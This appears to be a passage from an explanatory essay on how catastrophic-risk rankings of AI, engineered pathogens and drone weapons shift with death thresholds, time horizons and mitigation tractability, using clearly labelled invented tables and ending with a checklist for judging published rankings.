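At a low threshold, small weapons rank first. The drone attack in Homs alone exceeded the 50 deaths or serious injuries specified in California's SB-53, whereas no known attack with an engineered organism has killed that many people. At a million deaths, engineered pandemics rank first in the 2008 survey. At 800 million deaths and at extinction, both groups in the 2022 tournament ranked AI above engineered pathogens. Small weapons probably rank last at those two levels, since Kallenborn and Ackerman left drones off their list of weapons that could end humanity directly.

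The length of the period can also change the order, because the risks may not grow at the same rate. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% by 2030 and 2.13% by 2100. A constant yearly risk would have put about 0.2% before 2030, so they evidently expected most of the danger to come later. An invented example shows what this does to a ranking. Suppose the risk of an epidemic stays at 0.3% a year, while the risk from a capability jump starts at 0.05% and doubles every year:

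| Period | Epidemic | Capability jump |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 0.6% | 0.15% |
| Five years | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Seven years | 2.1% | 6.2% |

The epidemic is four times as likely as the jump over two years, they are equally likely over five, and the jump is about three times as likely over seven. A funder with a two-year budget and one with a ten-year plan could therefore agree on every yearly figure and still rank the risks differently. In reality the doubling might stop or safeguards might catch up, so the accuracy of a long forecast depends on its assumptions about both.

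Ranking risks by how much mitigation would reduce them can change the order even within the Delphi study's list. Under business as usual, the study rates power centralization as slightly more likely to cause a catastrophe than competitive dynamics, the danger that a race between AI developers leads them to release unsafe systems. But mitigation lowers the estimated probability by almost ten percentage points for competitive dynamics and by seven for power centralization. Someone choosing what to work on might therefore prefer competitive dynamics.

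That is weaker evidence about tractability than it seems. The researchers described mitigation only briefly, so different experts may have imagined different policies, and they did not ask which measures would work or how much those would cost. Risks that were rated higher to begin with also had more room to fall. In the comments on MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, one expert argued that dangerous capabilities are hard to predict and control, and that catastrophic misuse remains possible even with safety measures.

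For the three routes themselves, nobody has published comparable figures on tractability, so the test has to use invented ones. Suppose the same budget is available for each risk over a decade:

| Route | Risk over the decade | Share of the risk the budget removes | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability jump | 5% | 5% | 0.25 |
| Engineered organism | 3% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Small weapons | 0.15% | 50% | 0.075 |

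A sudden jump in AI capability is the largest of the three risks, but the budget would do the most good if spent on engineered organisms. Spending it on AI would rank first if that removed more than 12% of the risk from a jump, instead of 5%. Nobody has measured how much any limit on AI lowers that risk, so an assessor can't rule out either figure.

Small weapons can't rank first at equal cost, because removing the whole risk would save only 0.15 points. But they could offer the best value for a smaller sum. If the same halving of the risk cost a tenth as much, each dollar would achieve about 25% more than a dollar spent on engineered organisms. All of this depends on the 0.15% figure, which is a guess. If the true figure were ten times higher, small weapons would rank first even at equal cost.

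### A checklist for published rankings

- What counts as a catastrophe? In the 2008 survey, engineered pandemics fall from first place to last as the threshold rises from a million deaths to extinction.
- Do the figures cover the same period? Setting 21% over five years beside 1.5% a year turns a threefold gap into a 14-fold one.
- Which disasters does each category contain? The Delphi study's figure for weapons combines drones, viruses and malware, and adding it to the figure for dangerous capabilities counts some disasters twice.
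- Does the estimate depend on a condition, or count only the part due to AI? The 1.5% assumes an AI as good as top virologists but includes epidemics that have nothing to do with AI.
- Is it an average or a median? Five people can have an average of 21.6% and a median of 5%.
- How many people answered, and how did the researchers find them? Seven people produced the experts' side of the hundredfold gap.
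- Have the forecasters been right about this kind of question? Accuracy on short-term questions had no clear link with views on extinction.
- Does the ranking show the size of the risks or the good that more effort would do? In the invented budget, the largest risk is not the one where the money achieves most.
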